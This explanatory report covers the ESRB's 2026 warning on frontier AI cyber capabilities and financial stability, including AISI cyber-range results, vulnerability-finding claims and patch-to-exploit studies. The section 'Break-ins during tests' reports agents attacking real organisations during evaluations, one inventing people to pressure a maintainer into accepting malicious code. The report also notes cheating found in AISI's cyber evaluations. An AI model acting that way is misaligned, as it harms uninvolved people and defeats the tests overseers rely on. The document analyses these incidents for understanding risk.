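# The European Systemic Risk Board's July 2026 report on advanced AI and systemic risk in finance

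## The European Systemic Risk Board and its July 2026 publications

On 7 July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, published a formal warning and a 22-page report on AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. The ESRB's main claim is that these models are a source of systemic risk because they could make cyberattacks so frequent, fast or far-reaching that the damage goes beyond single banks and impairs the wider financial system. The report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), describes a structural increase in risk "for which no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists".

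The ESRB defines frontier AI models by their effect, as advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". The definition sets no threshold for size, computing power or test scores, so it also covers any later model of this kind that could materially affect such operations. The ESRB gives two examples, Claude Mythos from the American company Anthropic and GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, which were the only such models that developers had announced when it wrote. It says the companies trained both models to write good code rather than to find weaknesses in it, and that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses would presumably do better.

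The label is similar to a category in EU law but not the same. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a general-purpose model can be classed as one "with systemic risk" because of its capabilities, which gives its developer stricter duties. The ESRB uses "systemic risk" to mean risk to the financial system.

### What the ESRB does

The EU created the ESRB in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007. In February 2009 an expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended an EU-level body to oversee risk across the whole financial system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set one up in Frankfurt. The lawmakers said existing supervision had failed to detect risks building up in the system as a whole.

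A supervisor of individual firms checks whether a given bank holds enough capital, runs its systems competently and can survive its own losses. The ESRB looks for dangers that would not show up in an examination of any single firm. If thirty banks buy the same payment software, each purchase can be prudent and satisfy the bank's supervisor, but a flaw in the software would still hit all thirty in the same week. The ESRB's founding regulation adopts three criteria from earlier international work for judging an institution's importance to the financial system: its size, its links to other institutions, and how easily others could replace it. The third criterion matters a good deal in the July report. If a mid-sized lender goes offline, its customers can borrow elsewhere. Firms that depend on a financial market infrastructure, a shared system for payments, clearing or settlement, have no such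 easy alternative, and the ESRB considers these infrastructures particularly vulnerable for that reason.

The ESRB's decisions are made by its General Board, which meets at least four times a year. The ESRB's *General Board* page lists the voting members as the governor of each member state's central bank, the president and vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), someone from the European Commission, the heads of the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. With 27 member states, that makes 37 votes, and central bankers hold most of them. National supervisors and the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, which directly oversees the largest euro area banks, attend without a vote. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, chairs the ESRB.

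No AI company, software maker or cybersecurity agency has a seat on the ESRB, which relies on outsiders for information about what the models can do. It qualifies many of its statements about capability with "reported" or "reportedly". It acknowledges in a footnote that data on real-world use are limited, though it finds the available evidence broadly consistent.

The ESRB "has no binding powers over its member institutions", according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*. It works through warnings, recommendations and opinions. The founding regulation requires two-thirds of the votes cast to make a warning public, so the July text had broad support on the Board before publication.

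### Three documents and a new rating

The formal act is the ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), number ESRB/2026/3 (the Warning). It fills six pages of the EU's Official Journal and consists of twenty numbered recitals giving the reasons for it, then an assessment of the risk and its implications, then a list of legal definitions. The report, which the ESRB calls a note, contains the analysis. It describes how the models change cyber risk, reproduces a chart from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and ends with three hypothetical scenarios.

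The press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026), is the shortest of the three. It contains the Board's new risk rating and a call on the EU to scale up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy" in this field, neither of which is in the Warning. The ESRB also welcomed a letter that the ECB's banking supervisors addressed that day to the heads of large euro area banks.

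| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | The General Board keeps the risk of cyberattack at "elevated" |
| 1 June | Cut-off date for the data in the report |
| 25 June | The General Board adopts the Warning and rates systemic cyber risk "severe" |
| 2 July | The ESRB publishes the outcomes of the June meeting, including the new rating |
| 7 July | The ESRB publishes the Warning, the report and the press release |
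| 16 July | The Warning appears in the Official Journal |

The ESRB dates the report to June in the last recital of the Warning, but the report's cover is dated July and the two documents were published together. The 1 June cut-off matters more. The first models of this kind had appeared only that spring, so the ESRB was judging them on a few months of evidence at most.

The ESRB raised its rating of cyber risk from elevated to severe in three months. It uses three grades, colour-coded in its annual report for the year to March 2026: yellow for systemic risk, orange for elevated systemic risk and red for severe systemic risk. In March the Board judged the risk of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure "elevated" and attributed this to geopolitical tensions. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026) does not mention AI. Its *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting*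 (2026) records that macro-financial risks had abated, after news of an agreement to end the war in the Middle East, while cyber risk had become severe. The Board said that frontier AI models structurally increase that risk.

Cyber risk therefore reached the top grade at a meeting where the Board was otherwise somewhat relieved, so the step is hard to attribute to general pessimism. The grade is still a judgement, and the ESRB published no probability of a systemic attack or estimate of losses alongside it. On 4 December, iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026), a Greek news item, reported that the ESRB had again raised the alarm over financial stability, with cyberattacks and AI in the headline.

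### One flaw in a bank's software

An invented example makes the technical terms easier to follow. A software company sells forty European banks the module that runs their online banking. When someone asks to see an account, the module checks that the person has logged in, but its programmers forgot to make it check that the account belongs to that person. Any customer can therefore get into somebody else's account by changing the account number in the request.

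The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day until the software company fixes it, whether or not the company knows about it. An exploit is the tool or method that uses the flaw to gain access. Here it might be a short script that logs in once and then works through account numbers in order. The next step could be weaponisation, which means adapting the script to handle each bank's settings and run against many banks on demand. The remedy is a patch, an update that adds the missing check. The software company has to write it, and each of the forty banks has to test and install it. Defenders can do this safely only between the discovery of the flaw and its use in attacks, an interval the ESRB calls a time buffer.

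Two further terms look almost alike. Suppose that over one winter several criminal gangs, with no contact between them, steal from customers at fifteen of the forty banks. Each bank repays its customers and repairs its systems. Many institutions are under pressure from attacks that are independent of each other, and the ESRB calls this systematic risk. (In investment theory the same word means the part of a portfolio's risk that diversification cannot remove, which is a different idea.)

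Suppose instead that the attackers reach all forty banks in one day. The banks switch off online payments to stop the losses, wages and rents do not arrive, and frightened customers withdraw money from banks that nobody has attacked. The danger of such an outcome is systemic risk, which the European Parliament and Council defined in 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Independent attacks can also cause systemic damage if they become too many or too severe for the system to absorb. The ESRB does not give a number for that threshold.

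The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, already requires financial firms to prepare for attacks on their technology. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other kinds of financial firm. They must manage the risks in their systems, report serious incidents to their supervisors, test their defences and keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers. Some larger firms must also let testers stage realistic attacks on their live systems. The European Supervisory Authorities oversee the suppliers most important to the sector. The ESRB calls DORA a comprehensive framework and uses several of its definitions in the Warning. In the report, the ESRB also sees gaps, above all in the registers. Some firms are exempt from keeping one, and the entries may miss dependencies further down the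 supply chain, such as a piece of open-source code inside a commercial product.

### The argument in outline

The ESRB reasons that critical vulnerabilities in widely used software were rarely found because the work was slow and few specialists could do it, so banks could deal with them as they arose. It reports that frontier AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities across all major operating systems and combine several minor ones into a serious attack. The models also reduce the skill and money an attack requires, so more people can attempt one, with more vulnerabilities to exploit.

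Experts used to need days or weeks to craft a weaponised exploit, but the ESRB says frontier AI models can do it in minutes or hours. A bank that takes three weeks to test and install a patch could often finish in time before, but would now almost always be late.

Having more vulnerabilities to fix in less time strains a bank's operations. Banks rank vulnerabilities by severity, fix the worst first and test each patch before installing it. If a great many critical ones arrive within a few weeks, the ranking stops helping because everything near the top is urgent. The bank can test less and risk a faulty patch causing an outage, or test properly and stay open to attack in the meantime. Either choice can interrupt services, so disruption could rise even if the number of successful attacks did not.

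In the ESRB's account, trouble spreads from one firm to others because firms use the same cloud providers, commercial software and open-source components, so one flaw can leave many of them open to attack at once. Unequal access to the models makes this worse. Most of the leading AI developers are outside the EU, and European institutions cannot assume that they will get the newest models early. Smaller firms also have fewer specialists, and fixed costs such as licences for defensive tools weigh more heavily on them than on a large bank. The Board worries in the Warning that the weakest link in the chain may affect the stability of the whole.

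The last step in the chain is a loss of confidence. Repeated failures, even short ones, could lead customers and investors to move their money to firms or countries that look safer, and institutions that had suffered no breach would lose funds too. This step is the least documented, because the ESRB cites no bank run that began with a cyberattack and presents its scenarios without implying how likely they are. Its argument relies on a plausible mechanism and the difficulty of replacing payment and settlement systems if people stop trusting them.

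The ESRB expects the models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as it believes earlier technologies did. But it expects the defensive gains to arrive gradually over the next few years, and it is alarmed that attackers may benefit first. The reason it gives is mostly organisational. Attackers can use a new tool as soon as they have it, while a bank has to keep its services running, follow rules on testing and change, wait for its vendors and maintain old systems that weren't designed with security in mind.

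One objection is that defenders had a head start in spring 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their most capable cyber models from the general public and given them to selected companies and governments for defensive work. The ESRB answers that attackers will probably obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open release. That seems right, but it leaves open how long the head start will last, which matters because a bank could do much more patching in a year than in a month.

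All of this concerns attacks on the technology of finance. The report does not cover AI that trades securities or decides on loans, or a fall in AI companies' share prices. It discusses a bank's own use of AI only because managers and authorities struggle to see where the bank uses it, which slows their response to an incident. The ESRB covers AI share prices in its annual report, under the risk of a sharp market correction, and its Advisory Scientific Committee has written a separate report on AI and systemic risk. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, has one special feature on financial firms' adoption of AI and another on the link between AI and cyberattacks, and it covers AI companies' borrowing under financial markets.

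## The UK test of AI models on a simulated company network

The ESRB's argument depends on what AI models can do, and the only measurements of this in its report come from one test, "The Last Ones". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models for dangerous abilities, built the test. According to the ESRB, the latest models can complete every step, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average.

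### How the test works

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. It imitates a company's internal network. AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives its size as about 20 machines in four sections. The experts who built it planted vulnerabilities in a chain of 32 steps, from a first look around the network (reconnaissance) to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. The ESRB copied this estimate into a footnote, including AISI's words "we estimate", so it looks like the ESRB's own calculation.

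AISI runs each model as an agent, giving it a goal and a way to run commands on the network. The model then acts, reads the result and picks its next action without human help. AISI scores the model by the number of steps it completes and plots that score against the number of tokens the model uses. A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one, and the count covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so older parts of the record are replaced with a summary as the attempt goes on, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The model is told when it has finished the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress.

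The model starts inside the network, so the test doesn't cover getting past a firm's outer defences. The steps also form a sequence, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 scores nothing for later steps it might have managed. An early version of Claude Mythos had a similar problem on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It failed in the ordinary office-computing part, and AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. A score of 34% therefore measures how far a model got, and the model could have more than a third of the skills the attack requires.

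### The ESRB's figures and AISI's

The ESRB took its chart of the results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May 2026. AISI had reported its first results for Mythos in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the model, which did better.

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
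| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late-2025 models, on the ESRB's figure | End of 2025 | About 11 (34%) | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 (50%) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 (69%) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | On AISI's chart only | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | On AISI's chart only | 6 of 10 |

The ESRB is right that the latest models can complete every step, in that two have done so, but neither does it reliably. The better one succeeded in six of its ten attempts. The other succeeded three times, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

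The 34% figure is not in the text of AISI's May post, so the ESRB presumably read it off the chart. It looks sound, because AISI said in July that a newer model that stalled around step 11 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Eleven of 32 steps is 34%.

The ESRB's comparison of the two figures is less sound, because it sets an average for the older models against the best attempts of the newer ones. The average score rose from 34% for the late-2025 models to 50% in February and 69% in April, doubling in about five months. That is a steep rise, but much smaller than one from a third of the test to all of it.

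The ESRB also says that the comparison holds the budget constant and that the results illustrate the models' costs. But the comparison fixes the number of tokens, and a Mythos token costs several times as much as an Opus 4.6 token. Still, AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Even at several times that price, and allowing for failed attempts, completing the simulated attack would probably cost less than 20 hours of a specialist's time. This cost comparison is better evidence than the percentages for the ESRB's claim that attacks are getting cheaper.

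One range is weak evidence for a claim about a whole class of models, but a second set of AISI results supports the same conclusion. AISI maintains a suite of shorter, self-contained security tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too. Results from METR, a non-profit that does similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

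These estimates also have weaknesses, which AISI sets out. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured human completion times for those. Both new models solved nearly all of the six, so the suite can no longer measure the limits of their ability. In July AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets round the intended task can score without the skill being tested, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

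### An undefended network

The most serious objection to the range is its lack of defences. AISI says the range has none of the active defenders and defensive software that real networks often have, and that a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The ESRB's description of the range omits this limit.

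The omission is important for a large bank, which has people and software watching for intruders. An agent that tries one thing after another for millions of tokens produces a lot of activity for them to detect. The results apply more directly to a small firm with an old network that nobody monitors overnight. This doesn't remove the ESRB's concern, which is about the weakest link, but the test gives little information about the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

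In other ways, the test understates what models can do. AISI uses a simple set-up with no special tuning, and Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, found across seven benchmarks that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so a fixed limit can increasingly understate what the newest models can do. They describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do with simple methods. A well-funded attacker could spend more and build better tools around the model. Nobody has measured whether that would make up for the presence of defenders. AISI said in the spring that it was working on ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which would be well suited to testing this.

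The ESRB says these models can carry out "fully automated" attacks. In a footnote, it explains that this means someone can put the models into a pipeline, a set of programs in which each stage passes its results to the next, and the pipeline can then carry out the attack without human intervention. The ESRB adds that the whole attack chain need not be autonomous. A person still chooses the target and builds the pipeline. This fits AISI's test quite well, since AISI supplied the goal, the tools and the way in.

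### What the developers reported

AISI's results do not cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the two models the ESRB names. AISI tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not intend the Cyber version to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained the Cyber version mainly to be more permissive, so that approved security staff would get fewer refusals. The ESRB presents both developers as holding back their most capable cyber models. That fairly describes Anthropic and Mythos in the spring, but OpenAI had already put a model about as capable as GPT-5.5-Cyber on general release and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse.

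The range also provides little evidence about the ability most important to the ESRB's argument, which is finding new flaws in widely used software. Evidence of that ability comes mainly from Anthropic. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The ESRB's statement about unknown flaws in all major operating systems closely follows this announcement.

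Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave more detailed figures. Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had so far patched 75.

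Security specialists have questioned these claims. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security). He denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before there is a patch would help attackers. Withholding details until then is normal practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the findings.

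Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic had claimed 26,153 findings by then, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity thinks the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of findings are real. They may, but more than 2,000 reported findings were still awaiting a fix, and withdrawing a mistaken report is quicker than writing and releasing a patch. The gap in severity ratings is more solid evidence, and Anthropic's own reviewers had found something similar in May. Both sets of figures suggest that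 between half and two-thirds of the flaws the model rates as serious really are.

Results also vary a lot from one program to another. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a real vulnerability.

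A different objection is that Mythos is not unusually capable. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained the best-known flaws Mythos had found. All eight models he tried found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one recovered the full reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing system, and he concedes that he had already done part of the job by picking out the right code. Finding that code is much of the difficulty in a large program. Most of the small models also still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched version, so anyone using them would have many false alarms to sort through.

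Mozilla's fixes and the outside reviews are strong evidence that Mythos finds many serious flaws. It is much less clear that Mythos is far ahead of other AI systems. The ESRB's concern depends only on the first claim. If Fort is right that cheap models in a well-built system can do much of the same work, the ESRB has more to worry about, because restricting access to one model would do less to slow attackers.

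### Break-ins during tests

When the ESRB wrote its report, it had little data on how the models behave outside the laboratory. Some data came by accident over the following months, when models that were supposed to attack test networks attacked real ones.

AISI had one of these accidents itself. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut the test down within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several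 cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI could not say at the time how far the model had believed it was in an exercise. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. AISI had also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

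The developers had similar accidents. The trade magazine Mobile Europe reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an AI start-up during testing and that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic had counted four incidents by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

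These incidents partly answer the objection that AISI's range is artificial, since the models got into systems that nobody had prepared for them. They are weaker evidence about banks, because a start-up's defences may be no better than the range's. They also point to a danger that the ESRB hardly considers. Its report is about criminals and hostile states using the models, but the people in charge here were security testers who did not mean to attack anyone. A bank that runs such a model to test its own defences could have a similar accident.

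### How soon other models catch up

Access restrictions work only for closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the maker cannot withdraw it later. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long access restrictions can give defenders a head start.

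AISI measured that gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has many more of them, but the range is closer to what an attacker would have to do. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind an even older Claude model on the range, so skill at separate tasks does not always carry over to a long attack.

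The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus. Safeguards hardly hindered the test. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 later in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is the upper end of AISI's range, so the narrowing AISI saw in the first half of the year had not clearly continued.

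If the usual lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, which was released in April, would have been due in October or November 2026, within a few weeks of the publication of Epoch AI's estimate. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned in July that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open-weight developers can repeat them. The open-weight models it tested then were still stopping about a third of the way through the range. The delay may well be longer than usual, though probably still months rather than years. The lag also applies only to models that their makers choose to publish, so it cannot be used to predict when a closed model might leak or be stolen.

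## Patching software when attacks come within hours

If attackers get such models, the harm they can do to a single bank depends largely on how fast it can patch its software. The ESRB describes three linked channels inside a firm: faster discovery of vulnerabilities brings more patches, faster exploits leave less time to install each one, and rushed changes cause outages of their own.

### From discovery to installation

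In the earlier invented example, forty banks use an online banking module that lacks an account check. If an outside security researcher finds the flaw, by custom she reports it privately to the software company and tells no one else while the company writes a patch. The ESRB says this period is usually 90 days, but no law sets it, and the researcher and the company can agree on a different one. When the patch comes out, each bank tries it on a copy of its own systems to check that payments and logins still work, then installs it at a quiet hour.

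Attackers have traditionally been slow too. The ESRB notes that the public material is often only a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real but is not yet usable in an attack. Someone then had to build an exploit and adapt it to a particular target.

| Step | Usual pace | What a capable model changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone finds the vulnerability | Rare finds by scarce specialists | Many more finds, by defenders and attackers |
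| The maker writes a patch in private | Up to 90 days | An attacker may find the same vulnerability meanwhile |
| The maker releases the patch | One day | The patch shows attackers where to look |
| Attackers build an exploit | Days or weeks of expert work | Minutes or hours, on the ESRB's figures |
| The bank tests and installs the patch | Often weeks | Less, because the bank must still check its own systems |

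The 90-day custom works only if nobody else finds the same vulnerability in the meantime. That was fairly likely when finding one took a specialist months, but it is less likely if hundreds of people can point similar models at the same code. A shorter period would reduce the danger but give software makers less time per patch when they have more patches to write.

For many of the vulnerabilities that attackers use, the buffer between a patch's release and the first attack had gone before the new models appeared. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's threat researchers put the average interval at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attacks before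 a patch as routine. The average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and a few that they had used for months before a patch would lower it considerably. Still, faster patching could not have stopped attacks that came before the patch. The "collapse" that the ESRB attributes to frontier AI models had therefore partly happened without them, and their clearest new contribution is to what happens after a patch is released.

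### What a patch gives away

A patch fixes a vulnerability on the systems that install it, but attackers can also study the patch to find the vulnerability and exploit it on systems that haven't. In the invented module, the old version lets any logged-in customer through and the new version adds one check, so anyone who compares the two can see what was missing. Real patches are harder to read, especially when the maker publishes only the finished program without its source code, so comparing versions used to take experts a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

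In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far AI speeds up the exploitation of "N-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's maker has disclosed but some users have not yet patched. They gave several models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the scripts in web pages. Claude Mythos Preview triggered the underlying flaw in 14 cases, the first after about 12 minutes. It turned eight of those into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two exploits.

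Windows was a harder test because Microsoft keeps its source code private. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of the system. The exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost an average of about $2,000 each in usage fees. Microsoft's managed update service, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively quick, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

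These results support the ESRB's claim that exploits now take hours, with some reservations. Fewer than half of the patches in either test led to an exploit, so the post exaggerates in saying that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The Firefox exploits worked against the script engine alone, without the full browser's other barriers. The Windows exploits help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Anthropic had also switched off its public models' safeguards for testing.

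Most of these reservations stopped applying in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar test at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. This time the target was the whole browser. The model built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, the fastest took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards interfered.

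The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment, and a criminal group would have to bear at least some of that cost. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, on which the team spent about another $100,000. Published fixes therefore give attackers a cheap way into some well-maintained software, but not yet all of it.

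The ESRB uses the phrase "unpatchable time windows" for periods in which a firm would have to develop, test and install a patch faster than attackers can use it to find the flaw. Firefox users can face a period with no update to install, because Mozilla develops the browser in the open and a fix appears in the public code before users receive the update. The median wait was 19 days for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. With commercial software, the window usually opens on the day the patch is released. If a bank needs four days to test a patch and attackers need one day to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for three days. During that time, it can restrict access to the system, watch it closely or switch it off.

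Software makers can shorten the window more easily than banks can. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also updates weekly. This is a large improvement, but GLM-5.3 never took more than two days.

### A bank that falls behind

The number of patches is a separate problem from the speed of attacks, and some invented figures show how it builds up. Suppose a bank can test and install 40 critical patches a week, and that 0.1% of tested patches still cause an outage. For years about 30 arrive each week and the bank keeps up, but then the number rises to 60 a week.

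If the bank keeps testing every patch, its backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. The bank gets through 40 patches a week, so a patch that joins the end of the queue at that point waits five weeks to be installed, even though the bank is working as fast as before.

The bank could instead install all 60 patches as they arrive, without testing. If 1% of untested patches cause an outage, expected outages rise from 0.04 a week (40 × 0.001) to 0.6 a week (60 × 0.01), or from about one every six months to one every 12 days.

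| Choice when 60 patches arrive each week | Queue after ten weeks | Expected outages per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test everything, install 40 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Test 40, install the other 20 untested | None | 0.24 |
| Install all 60 untested | None | 0.6 |
| Expand capacity to 60 and test everything | None | 0.06 |

The last row shows that most of the extra outages come from skipping the tests, and few from the larger number of patches. A real bank would probably choose something like the second row, testing patches for its payment systems and installing those for less important systems untested. It would still have an outage about once a month.

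The overload also starts abruptly, because this bank has no queue at 39 patches a week but a steadily growing one at 41. The length of the surge therefore matters as much as its size. If arrivals fell from 60 to 20 a week after the first ten weeks, the bank would clear its backlog in another ten. If they stayed at 60, it would need more staff or faster tests. More staff would shorten the queue but not the time each test takes, so the unpatchable window would remain.

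The example probably overstates the burden because it treats each patch as a separate job. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into cumulative updates, so a bank tests one package even when it fixes hundreds of vulnerabilities. The example is more realistic for a bank that uses hundreds of products from different makers, each with its own updates.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The only real example the ESRB gives of a damaging update is the CrowdStrike outage. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for intruders. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so an error in reading the file crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated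 that the file affected about 8.5 million devices.

Financial firms were among those affected. Staff at some banks could not log in, and the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements stopped publishing, though trading continued. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. That figure includes losses at airlines, hospital companies and other firms outside finance.

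The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one bad update can stop thousands of firms on the same morning, but weaker evidence for the ESRB's point about banks that patch in a hurry. CrowdStrike was sending out a routine file, not rushing to fix a vulnerability, and the file went to customers automatically, so banks had no chance to test it. A bank that installs its own patches can start with a few machines and stop if those fail. It can also usually remove a bad patch, though this is much harder when a computer will not start.

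A closer parallel would be a software maker that faces a surge of vulnerabilities, tests its patches less and sends them straight to customers' machines. Makers are already moving towards more frequent updates, so the ESRB's comparison may become more apt.

### What a bank can give up

The ESRB lists four ways for a bank to cope, each with a drawback. Patching quickly risks destabilising its systems. Assessing and testing first leaves known vulnerabilities open. Ranking vulnerabilities by risk leaves the less severe ones unfixed for a long time, and an attacker may be able to combine several of them into a serious attack. The bank can also shift to a different approach and accept that it may not fix severe vulnerabilities fast enough.

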